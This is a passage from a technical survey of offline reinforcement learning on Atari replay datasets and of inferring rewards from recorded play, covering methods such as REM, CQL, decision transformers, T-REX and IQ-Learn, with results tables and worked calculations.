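score of the offline RL policy − score of the cloned policy

estimates how much it helps to know the reward. This number also matters for reward learning, since it gives a rough idea of how much a method could gain by inferring the reward correctly.

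Rewards help a learner identify which parts of the recording are worth copying and combine good moves from different episodes into play that no recorded policy achieved. The first benefit is large in full replay data, because cloning copies the agent's early, unskilled play along with its later play. Some of the gap between the methods may instead come from a larger network, better tuning, or a built-in preference for recorded actions that would help even if the rewards were wrong.

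### How untried actions mislead Q-learning

An offline Q-learning program can't correct an overrated move by trying it, and the Bellman target makes this worse by taking the largest estimate, which is often the one with the largest error. Suppose all 18 actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the largest estimate will be about 1.8 points too high. If every later target contains the same error, the total overstatement approaches

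0.99 × 1.8 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 180 points.

This is a problem because it raises the estimated values of some actions more than others, and the program chooses actions by comparing those values. Training on the recording keeps correcting the estimates for recorded actions, but not for the others. The finished policy may then choose an action precisely because the recording contains little data about it.

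### Four ways to limit the damage

**Random ensemble mixture (REM)** trains many value estimates at once and mixes them at random. Agarwal and colleagues used 200 estimates, which share a network except for its last layer. For each batch of recorded steps, the program draws 200 random numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them by their sum, which gives weights α₁, α₂, … that add up to 1. The error on a step is

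Δ = Σ αₖ·Qₖ(s, a) − r − γ · (the largest Σ αₖ·Q′ₖ(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where Q′ is the less frequently updated copy of the network. Training reduces the average Huber loss of Δ, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

Suppose three estimates for RIGHT on the next screen are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and those for LEFT are 0.3, 0.2 and 1.0. A target based on the third estimate alone would use LEFT, which that estimate overrates. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is 0.61 for RIGHT and 0.41 for LEFT, so the target uses RIGHT. REM does not exclude any action, and it plays the game using the plain average of the estimates.

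**BCQ** restricts Q-learning to plausible recorded actions, so an action that the player almost never took cannot enter the target, whether it is overrated or good.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** allows every action but lowers the values of those that the data do not support. The version that Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used for comparison has the loss

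L = Q-learning loss + w · [log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a)],

where a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions a′, and w was 1 in their main experiment. If the recorded action RIGHT has a value of 1 and the untried LEFT has a value of 3, the term in brackets is about 2.1. Reducing it pushes LEFT down and RIGHT up until the rewards give a reason to stop. The bracket is also exactly the cloning loss of a policy that turns action values into probabilities with a softmax. CQL is therefore partly an imitation method, which complicates any attempt to credit its whole lead over cloning to the reward.

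**Return-conditioned transformers** avoid Bellman targets altogether. The network of Lee and colleagues reads a sequence of images, returns, actions and rewards, and learns to predict the next return, action and reward. Here the return is the sum of the clipped rewards still to come in the episode. During play, the program first chooses a return R that is both plausible and high, using

P(R | expert) ∝ P(R) · exp(10 · (R + 20) / 120),

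where P(R) is the network's own prediction and R ranges from −20 to 100. It then chooses an action that fits this return. An increase of 30 in R multiplies its weight by about 12, so a return of 40 with a predicted probability of 5% becomes slightly more likely than a return of 10 with a probability of 50%. Like filtering episodes by return, this method can mistake luck for skill.

### Results on DQN Replay and RL Unplugged

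Agarwal and colleagues trained their offline methods on all 60 games. The DQN-normalised scores below come from their longer runs, which used five times as many updates as the original agent.

| Offline method | Median | Games in which it beat DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| Ensemble-DQN, with a separate target for each estimate | 111.0% | 39 |
| Averaged Ensemble-DQN, with one average target | 112.1% | 43 |
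| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

REM's median slightly exceeds the 119% reached by C51, an improved variant of DQN that learned by playing. REM also did better than the two simpler ensembles, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the noise from its random weights. But DQN with a newer optimiser beat the recorded agent in 41 games, so most of the success does not depend on REM's loss. The comparison includes no cloning policy, so it cannot show how much the rewards contributed.

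In RL Unplugged, Gulcehre and colleagues found that BC performed poorly on the Atari data, while BCQ, REM and IQN did at least as well as the best recorded policy. They were surprised that standard Q-learning methods could compete with BCQ, which was designed for offline data, and even surpass it on the 37 test games. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) list the DQN-normalised scores over all 46 games in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, and add two methods that they developed or adapted.

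| Method | Use of recorded rewards | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | None | 53.3% | 48.5% |
| DQN | Q-learning | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| IQN | Q-learning with a range of possible returns | 100.8% | 96.1% |
| BCQ | Q-learning restricted to plausible recorded actions | 107.5% | 120.0% |
| REM | Q-learning with random mixtures | 107.9% | 113.5% |
| CRR | Cloning of the actions that look good by estimated value | 155.6% | 271.2% |
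| MuZero Unplugged | Planning with a learned model of the game | 265.3% | 595.5% |

By this measure, using the reward adds about 55 points with REM and 212 with MuZero Unplugged. MuZero Unplugged learns a model that predicts the rewards and values that would follow a sequence of moves. It uses this model to search through possible sequences, both to improve its training targets and to choose moves during play. It matched or beat the recorded DQN agent in 44 of the 46 games.

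MuZero's network is much larger than DQN's, but that alone doesn't explain the result. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network for cloning, its median was 54.0%, almost the same as the ordinary clone's. They also trained one network to predict both the recorded actions and the coming rewards. Choosing moves by the predicted action probabilities gave a median of 54.0%, and choosing the move with the highest predicted value gave 159.2%. The data, network and training were identical, so the 105-point difference comes from using the reward information to choose moves. This is probably the cleanest estimate of the gap between imitation and reward learning on these recordings.

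*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaces MuZero Unplugged's search with a one-step look-ahead and reports an interquartile mean of 194% on the RL Unplugged Atari data. In the same comparison, MuZero Unplugged reached 151%, CRR 105% and CQL 83.5%. These interquartile means should not be ranked against the medians above.

The order of the methods changes when data is scarce. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared game scores after training on 1% and 10% of the data in five games, including these three:

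| Game and share of data | QR-DQN | REM | CQL | MuZero Unplugged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1% | −13.8 | −6.9 | 19.3 | −16.2 |
| Pong, 10% | 15.1 | 8.9 | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Breakout, 1% | 7.9 | 11.0 | 61.1 | 251.9 |
| Breakout, 10% | 151.2 | 86.7 | 269.3 | 485.8 |
| Seaquest, 1% | 673 | 500 | 779 | 4,964 |
| Seaquest, 10% | 2,985 | 3,937 | 3,674 | 8,556 |

With 1% of the data, CQL plays Pong almost perfectly while the other three lose badly. CQL's conservative value estimates seem to matter most when the data leaves many actions untested. But MuZero Unplugged, which has no such safeguard, is far better at Breakout and Seaquest, so conservative estimates are not the only way to cope with little data.

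The size of the gap also depends on the task. In the robot part of RL Unplugged, Gulcehre and colleagues found that cloning was among the best methods on the hardest tasks. On one of these, which requires a simulated humanoid to run, cloning scored 382 out of 1,000, while D4PG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous movements, scored 1.7 even though its training used the rewards.

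### One network for 41 games

The methods described so far train a new network for each game. Lee and colleagues instead trained a single transformer with 200 million parameters on 41 games, using two of the five DQN Replay runs for each. Together, these runs contain 4.1 billion steps, from beginner to expert play. The transformer's interquartile mean score was 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the data it learned from.

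Training took eight days on 64 of Google's AI chips, so Lee and colleagues used only one training seed. Chance in training is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because five runs of a smaller version, with 40 million parameters, averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Sticky actions are a more serious concern. The researchers switched them off when testing the policies, but the recorded agents had to play with them, so the test may have been somewhat easier than the conditions that produced the 101%.

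The cloning baseline is a close match. It is the same transformer without the return, so it predicts what the recorded agents would do instead of what a high-scoring player would do. Lee and colleagues report that the return-conditioned version did better in 31 of the 41 games. Some of the average scores show how much the difference varies:

| Game | Return-conditioned transformer | Cloning transformer | CQL |
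|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 14,706 | 5,163 | 950 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 643 |
| Breakout | 290.6 | 185.6 | 62.0 |
| Boxing | 95.1 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| Double Dunk | −10.6 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Bank Heist | 5.0 | 63.1 | 20.0 |

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained 40-million-parameter models on only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns in each game. Cloning improved because it no longer had to copy beginners. The return-conditioned transformer did better when trained on all the data, and that version also beat the clone trained on the best 10%. Selecting good episodes therefore accounts for some of the transformer's advantage over cloning, but weaker play also contains useful information. Even the improved clone benefited indirectly from the score, which determined the episodes it copied.

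CQL did badly in this study, and larger networks did not help. Lee and colleagues suspected that Bellman targets become unstable in large networks trained on many games. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) soon showed that offline Q-learning can work well in that setting. Its version, trained on weaker play from 40 games, exceeded human level in 40% of them. On near-optimal data, it outperformed supervised methods that used 200 million parameters, with networks as small as half that size.

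*Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced JOWA, which trains a model of the games and a set of action values together. All methods in its comparison learned from 10% of the data and played 15 games. The results are interquartile means of human-normalised scores.

| Method | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JOWA | 150 million | 78.9% |
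| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 200 million | 49.8% |
| JOWA | 70 million | 47.6% |
| Scaled Q-learning | 80 million | 42.0% |

JOWA does well for its size, but these results don't show whether Q-learning or return conditioning is better in general. The transformer that beats scaled Q-learning here has more than twice as many parameters. Return conditioning has also developed further, for example in Tatematsu and Wachi's 2025 work on choosing target returns.

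### When theory favours offline RL

Rewards clearly help when learning from full replay data, but less obviously when the demonstrator is already good. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by proving limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy.

Their limits depend on four quantities. N is the number of recorded steps and |S| is the number of possible situations. H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, or roughly how many decisions ahead matter, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The fourth, C\*, measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is the smallest number for which

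d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C\*

holds for every situation and action, where d\* is how often the best policy takes that action there and μ is how often it appears in the data. Recordings of the best policy itself have C\* = 1. Assuming that no episode has a total discounted reward above 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls are at most

BC: (C\* − 1)·H/2 + |S|·H/N

Offline RL: √(C\*·|S|·H/N) + C\*·|S|·H/N

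More data reduces both terms for offline RL, but only the second term for BC. Cloning a flawed demonstrator perfectly still reproduces the flaws.

Suppose H is 100 and |S|·H/N is 0.01. With perfect demonstrations, the limit is 0.01 for BC and 0.11 for offline RL. Kumar and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on BC in this case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But if C\* rises to 1.01, the limit for BC rises to 0.51, while the limit for offline RL stays at about 0.11. A DQN agent that takes a random action once in a hundred decisions has a C\* of about 1.01, even if its preferred move is always the best one. For such an agent, the comparison makes BC look worse than it needs to, because the BC program in the proof copies the random moves instead of always taking the most likely action.

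Rewards can also help when demonstrations are near-perfect, if few decisions matter. Kumar and colleagues call a situation critical if only a few actions are good enough. In Pong, a situation is probably critical when the ball is about to reach the paddle, but not when it is on the far side. BC tries to copy the demonstrator's choice in every situation, while offline RL can learn from the rewards that many choices work equally well. Their proof covers one simplified case, in which the data include every situation and critical situations take up at most 1/H of the time.

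Their most surprising result concerns noisy demonstrations. If the data include enough examples of everything the best policy does often, the limit for offline RL grows with √H, while the limit for BC grows with H even with an equal amount of expert data. Quadrupling the horizon H then doubles the limit for offline RL but quadruples it for BC. Occasional mistakes in the demonstrations help here because they show how to recover.

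Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on seven Atari games. A trained reinforcement learning agent supplied the expert data, and earlier policies from its training supplied the noisy data. On expert data, ordinary CQL performed about as well as BC. When the researchers tuned CQL without playing the game, it beat BC, even though they reported BC's best result from any point in training. CQL trained on noisy data did much better than BC trained on an equal amount of expert data. A simpler method, which estimates the recorded player's value function and improves on that player's policy only once, did significantly worse than CQL on the noisy data.

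These are only seven games, and the theory assumes a countable list of situations with no neural network to generalise between them. When the recordings come from a single good player, using the reward may also add little to imitation. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, BCQ mostly only matched the noise-free player, and in 2026 Omi and colleagues got carefully tuned clones to 95% of their demonstrators' scores.

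### A passive learner with the same data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a case in which seeing the rewards was not enough to learn well. They trained two agents in tandem on each of 57 Atari games. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same design and trained on the same steps in the same order, but never chose a move during training. The only other difference was the random weights each network started with.

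The active agents learned to play, while the passive ones generally did much worse. After 100 million steps of training, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded situations on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the action that the active agent preferred, but less similar for the other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimation grew during training.

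In a harsher version, the researchers first trained an agent to play well and then copied it. The original stopped learning and only supplied data, while the copy continued to train on that data. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though it started with the same weights and could have stayed as good as the original by changing nothing.

Several further tests narrowed down the cause:

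- **Bellman targets.** Giving the passive agent the active agent's targets removed the overestimation, but reduced the difference in scores only slightly.
- **Actual returns.** The researchers replaced Bellman targets with the returns that followed each recorded move. The copied agent predicted these returns accurately and still played terribly.
- **Values for every action.** When the passive agent learned to reproduce the active agent's values for all actions, including untried ones, the difference shrank greatly and in some games disappeared.
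- **Its own experience.** Replacing 10–20% of the training data with the passive agent's own play helped substantially, and replacing half of it removed the problem.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the failure is a neural network's poor estimates for actions that are rare in the data. Bootstrapping, in which a program uses its own estimates in its training targets, amplifies the failure but does not cause it. Low average error on the recorded data does little to prevent the failure, because one badly overrated action is enough to make the policy go wrong. Pong is an exception, probably because few of its moves have irreversible consequences.

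These results seem to contradict the success of offline RL on DQN Replay. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference, since their agents trained on a moving window of only the latest million steps. A rough calculation supports this. At DQN Replay's final exploration rate, a million steps of an 18-action game contain only about 560 random choices of any particular action, spread over every situation in the game. Fifty million steps contain about 28,000, along with actions chosen by many earlier versions of the agent. But in their experiments a larger window mostly delayed the passive agent's decline, so the amount of data may not be the whole explanation. The learning method could matter too, although QR-DQN as a passive learner did better in some games and worse in others.

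### Does the data have to come from a similar agent?

A program can fail to learn from recordings made by a similar program. DQN Replay might suit Q-learning programs because a Q-learning program made it, but in the tandem experiments the passive agent had the same design as the active one and still failed. In RL Unplugged's humanoid task, the recordings came from D4PG agents, yet D4PG scored almost nothing when it learned from them offline.

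The learner also does not seem to need a design similar to that of the agent that produced the data. MuZero Unplugged and the return-conditioned transformer work very differently from DQN, yet both outplayed it after training on its recorded games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) used more than a million games of the strategy game StarCraft II, mostly between amateur human players. Its offline RL agents won over 90% of their games against an earlier agent trained by cloning. So offline RL can learn from human play, at least when the dataset is very large and each game has a clear winner.

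Results on small sets of human demonstrations were less encouraging for CQL. Kumar and colleagues also compared it with BC on four tasks, using data from people controlling a simulated robot hand. Tuned CQL scored higher than BC at hammering (78% against 71%) but lower at opening a door (79% against 86%). The two were about equal at handling a pen, and both failed completely at moving a ball to a target.

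A better explanation than similarity is that the data must cover the situations and actions the learned policy will favour, as the varied play of an agent that is still learning tends to do. It may also matter that the agent was trained to maximise the same score as the offline learner. Its mistakes then tend to be failed attempts to score, which are the examples a score-maximising learner needs. None of these experiments tests this directly, which would require changing the kind of player while keeping the amount and coverage of the data the same.

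## Inferring the reward with the score hidden

A reward learner tries to get some of the benefit of the recorded rewards without seeing any points. A full test on DQN Replay or RL Unplugged has five steps:

1. The tester removes the rewards from the recording.
2. The learner infers a reward function from what remains, which is the images, the actions and perhaps the order of the episodes.
3. The learner labels every recorded step with the inferred reward.
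4. An offline RL method trains a policy on the relabelled data.
5. The tester runs the policy in the game and reveals the score.

Very few studies, if any, seem to have done all of this on either dataset. The best-known Atari results come from recordings of other agents, and the learner also practised in the game, so the fourth step was not offline. Research on fully offline inference is fairly new and has mostly used other tasks. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described their method as the first offline IRL algorithm. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, tested theirs on simulated robots. Their method first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

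### Why demonstrations fit many rewards

Suppose a game has two situations, L and R, and the player chooses at every step which one to enter next. The recorded player always enters R. Let r(L) and r(R) be the rewards for entering each. A detour to L replaces one r(R) with one r(L) and changes nothing afterwards, so the recorded play is optimal whenever

r(R) ≥ r(L).

The recording shows only this. Rewards of 0 for L and 1 for R fit the recording, but so do 0 and 100, −5 and −1, or 0 and 0.

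Even more rewards fit if the reward can depend on where the player came from. The last column of this table adds γ·Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the original reward, with γ = 0.9, Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 10.

| Move | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| L to L | 0 | 0 |
| L to R | 1 | 10 |
| R to R | 1 | 0 |
| R to L | 0 | −10 |

A player who starts in L, goes to R and stays there gets a discounted total of 10 under both rewards, even though the reshaped reward seems to describe a player who enjoys arriving at R and gets nothing from being there. Reshaping changes the total of every endless sequence of moves from a given start by the same amount, so it never changes which policy is best.

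*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies the set of all rewards under which the demonstrator's policy earns the highest possible return. One such reward, which is always easy to find, gives 0 for the demonstrator's action and −1 for any other. A program that maximises this reward just imitates the demonstrator.

Offline data cannot determine the full set of rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior, because whether an untried action would have been better depends on where it leads, which the data don't show. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets, a smaller one containing only rewards that certainly fit and a larger one excluding only rewards that certainly do not. They use one recording of the demonstrator and another that is more exploratory. For Atari, a late-training slice of the replay data could serve as the first recording and the full data as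 the second, but the theory assumes a finite list of situations, which would be impractically long for Atari images.

Another way to handle the ambiguity is to estimate how probable each reward is. Older methods of this kind solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with DQN this would mean thousands of training runs, each lasting hours. Their method learns a policy and a distribution over rewards together, entirely offline. They applied it to medical records and simple control tasks.

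### Inverse reinforcement learning from Atari images

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted a method called adversarial IRL to images. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator, but one with a special form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, π is the learner's policy and f is the inferred reward. Suppose the learner chooses RIGHT with probability 0.2 on a screen where the demonstrator nearly always does. If exp(f) is 0.8, then D is 0.8, and the high reward leads the learner to choose RIGHT more often. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance, with D = 0.5 and f = log π(a|s). The inferred reward is then the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, so it may add little to what a good clone provides.

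Tucker and colleagues gave the learner eight trajectories from an agent trained with PPO on the real score. The basic version of their method never did better than random play on Atari. To stabilise training, they kept the average and spread of the inferred rewards constant and trained the discriminator on more of the learner's earlier play. They also tried compressing the images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to redraw a picture from a short summary. Ordinary autoencoders sometimes left out the ball in Pong, so they used one that sorted pixels by type of object.

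These changes were enough for near-expert play in Catcher, a simple game about catching falling blocks. In Enduro, the improved versions scored some points, while the basic version scored zero and the demonstrator more than 400. The improved versions learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but they still hit other cars. One difficulty is the size of the input. Four Atari images contain 28,224 numbers, while the input for a simulated humanoid robot contains 376.

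Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest between two networks by learning only action values. A softmax turns these values into a policy. The value of a situation is a smooth version of the largest action value,

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

and the inferred reward follows from rearranging the Bellman target:

r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γ·V(s′)

If RIGHT has a value of 5 and the next situation has a value of 4.5, the inferred reward with γ = 0.99 is 5 − 4.455 ≈ 0.55. The offline version of IQ-Learn minimises

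L = [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + (1/4α) · [Q(s, a) − γ·V(s′)]²

over the demonstrations, where α sets the strength of the second term. Garg and colleagues note that this is the same as the CQL loss with every reward set to zero, so the first bracket is again the cloning loss. The second is the inferred reward, which the square keeps small. The square also favours many small rewards over a few large ones. For example, one reward of 1 costs 40 times as much as 40 rewards of 0.025. This seems a poor match for Atari, where most steps earn nothing.

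The offline version could run on DQN Replay, but the Atari tests used an online version that learned from its own play as well as from 20 demonstrations per game. The demonstrations came from pretrained DQN agents in a public collection.

| Game | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| Beam Rider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
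| Q*bert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

These are impressive imitation results, especially since GAIL stayed near random play after a million steps. There is weaker evidence that IQ-Learn recovered the reward. In Pong, the inferred reward correlated at 0.67 with the real one, compared with 0.99 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The game scores measure the policy that IQ-Learn trained along with the reward, so they do not show whether a new program could learn Pong from the reward alone.

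### T-REX and the Bradley-Terry loss

Rankings narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations alone do. If one trajectory is ranked above another, a reward of zero everywhere no longer fits. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) built T-REX on this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The method does not need the demonstrator's actions.

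The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The model gives each item a positive strength w and assumes that item j beats item i with probability wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). T-REX sets the strength of a trajectory to exp(J), where J is the sum of its inferred rewards. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(Jⱼ) gives

P(j beats i) = exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(Jᵢ − Jⱼ)).

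Training should make the observed rankings as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, their probabilities multiply, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L = Σ log(1 + exp(Jᵢ − Jⱼ)), over all pairs in which j ranks above i.

Suppose a reward network gives a worse Pong clip a total of 1.2 and a better one 2.0. The probability of the correct ranking is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Reversing the totals gives a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. A reward of zero everywhere gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so training can improve on it.

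The loss depends only on the difference between the two totals. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the loss. But it can change the best policy, because a positive constant rewards keeping the game going.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 episodes from successive stages of a PPO agent's training and ranked them by their real scores. The reward network's input was stacks of four images with the score and number of lives covered. For most games it trained on 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, with the better clip starting no earlier in its episode than the worse one. A new PPO agent then played for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward.

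| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| H.E.R.O. | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. Each result is for the best of three training runs, which only the real score could identify, so the table slightly overstates how well T-REX does. The ranking of the twelve episodes also came from the real score, so the score was not completely hidden, although the 66 pairs they form give far less information than a reward at every step.

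T-REX sometimes did well even when its learned reward was inaccurate. In Q*bert, the reward extrapolated poorly to better play, but the agent found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge, which the demonstrations never showed. In Pong, the reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. A function kept the network's output between 0 and 1, so every extra step earned some reward, which may have contributed to this.

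Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of novice human players from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, again choosing 12 episodes per game and ranking them by the real score.

| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The method can therefore work with human play, at least in games without mazes and several competing aims. But the ranking relied on the assumption that the players wanted points, and T-REX could not detect whether some of them were exploring or just enjoying themselves.

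### Using the agent's whole history

T-REX needs someone to rank the episodes, by score or by comparing clips. DQN Replay can save this work, because the order in which Agarwal and colleagues recorded the episodes is a ranking if later play is usually better. Early play is useful here because it shows what the agent learned to avoid.

Brown and colleagues tested this idea on simulated robots but not on Atari. They ranked the same demonstrations by when PPO produced them, and the results were often similar to those with the true ranking. HalfCheetah, trained on its weakest set of demonstrations, travelled 51.4 units with the time-based ranking and 46.9 with the true one, while the best demonstration in that set travelled 12.5. Hopper did worse with the time-based ranking than with the true one (10.7 against 15.1), but both results were far above its best demonstration of 3.7. Both rankings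 failed badly on the better set of demonstrations for Ant, a four-legged robot.

Other methods try to explain each change in the agent's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes a setting called Learning from a Learner, in which an observer sees a sequence of improving policies and looks for a reward that explains every update. Suppose the learner adjusts its policy's parameters θ in the direction that increases its expected return J fastest:

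θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α·∇J(θₜ)

In Pong, the reward might be w₁ for each point won plus w₂ for each touch of the ball. The observer can estimate which change in θ would increase points and which would increase touches. If these directions are (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.4), and the learner's change in θ divided by α is (0.3, 0.1), then w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which means the learner was rewarded only for points.

The 2020 setting assumes the observer can see the policy's parameters, which DQN Replay does not include. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only situations and actions, but assumes the learner follows the update above with a known, small learning rate α. DQN's updates reduce the error in its value estimates, so they do not fit that update. A researcher could clone the agent at many points in a run and compare the clones, but would still need a model of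 how DQN learns.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can be sure of learning. They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero. An observer can do well just by assuming that the learner's latest action in each situation is the best one. The observer's total shortfall is then at most

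|S| + f(T),

where |S| is the number of situations and f(T) is the limit on the learner's own shortfall over T decisions. But no method can guarantee finding the reward itself. If the best action is worth 1 and the alternative is worth 0.9 or 0, the learner may abandon the alternative equally quickly in either case.

An observer can infer more about the reward from a learner that gradually settles on a Boltzmann policy, in which P(a|s) is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)). With β = 1, an action that is 0.1 points worse than the only alternative is chosen about 48% of the time, while one that is a full point worse is chosen about 27% of the time. The frequency of a mistake therefore shows how bad it is. A DQN agent is less informative because its deliberate random moves pick a disastrous action as often as a slightly bad one. It also does not strictly fit the no-regret model, because it never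 stops making random moves.

These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out success on Atari. A network that recognises the same kind of event on many screens may infer more than the theory guarantees. Still, the theory suggests that the agent's history is better evidence about which actions are good than about how many points they are worth.

### When later play is not better

The order of the episodes becomes unreliable once the agent stops improving. Suppose scores from individual Pong episodes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. If the agent improves by one point between two episodes, the earlier one still has a 43% chance of the higher score. With an improvement of six points, the chance falls to about 14%. In Brown and colleagues' Hopper experiment, T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs, but these errors came from swapping neighbours in the ranking, which are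 usually close in quality. Comparing episodes from widely separated stages of training is therefore safer than using every pair in a long plateau.

A ranking by date also misleads the reward network if the agent gets worse or never learns the game. Even a correct ranking can mislead it, because other things besides skill change over time. For example, the agent makes far fewer random moves after the first million steps. The network could separate early from late play by rewarding smooth movement, without learning anything about points. Leaving out the first million steps removes this clue. Late play also reaches screens that early play never did, and the network may reward these screens just because they are new. This works in a game where progress brings points, but the network learns little about why the agent tried to reach those screens.

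### What the agent was maximising

Even perfect reward inference on DQN Replay would recover the clipped, discounted objective the agent was trained to maximize, not the displayed score.

In Ms. Pac-Man, an ordinary dot is worth 10 points and the first ghost after a power pill is worth 200. Suppose one route collects five dots and another, equally long, catches one ghost. The ghost route earns more on the displayed score, 200 to 50. The dot route earns more under the clipped objective, 5 to 1 before discounting, because clipping reduces each reward to 1. A reward learner that preferred the dots would match the agent's objective but not the displayed score.

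No method can recover the difference between 10 and 200 points from this agent's preferences, because clipping removed it from the rewards the agent received. A learner might still guess the difference from other information, such as the digits on the screen, but it would then be reading the score instead of inferring the agent's aim. Pong is the best game for a first test because its rewards are already −1, 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. In other games, the tester should compare the inferred reward with both the clipped rewards and the score. If it matches the clipped rewards but not the score, the inference has worked, and the mismatch with the score is due to the agent's objective.

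When the agent ignores points several minutes away because of discounting, a reward learner that assumes γ = 1 may infer that those points carry no reward. Errors in the agent's value estimates also affect its behaviour, and IRL can wrongly attribute their effects to the reward. So in principle, inference can recover at most the clipped reward, and only up to changes that leave the agent's behaviour the same, such as rescaling and reshaping.

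### Checking a learned reward

**Correlation with the true reward** is the simplest check. The tester adds up the inferred rewards in each episode held out from training and correlates the totals with the clipped and displayed scores. In many games, longer episodes score more, so even a constant reward of 1 per step would correlate highly with the score. The inferred reward should have a clearly higher correlation than this constant.

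Conversely, step-by-step correlations can make a good reward look bad. In the two-situation example, the original and reshaped rewards lead to the same behaviour, but their correlation over the four moves is only 0.71.

**A distance between reward functions** can allow for reshaping. The best-known one is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

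C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·M,

where m(s) is the average reward over random moves from s, and M is the average over all situations. It then turns the correlation ρ between the two standard forms into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

In the two-situation example with equally likely moves, both rewards become 0.5 for entering R and −0.5 for entering L. Their correlation is 1 and their distance 0, while the opposite reward would have a distance of 1. EPIC is hard to use on Atari because it averages over random pairs of situations. Most pairs of screens could never follow each other in the game, so the true reward between them has no clear value.

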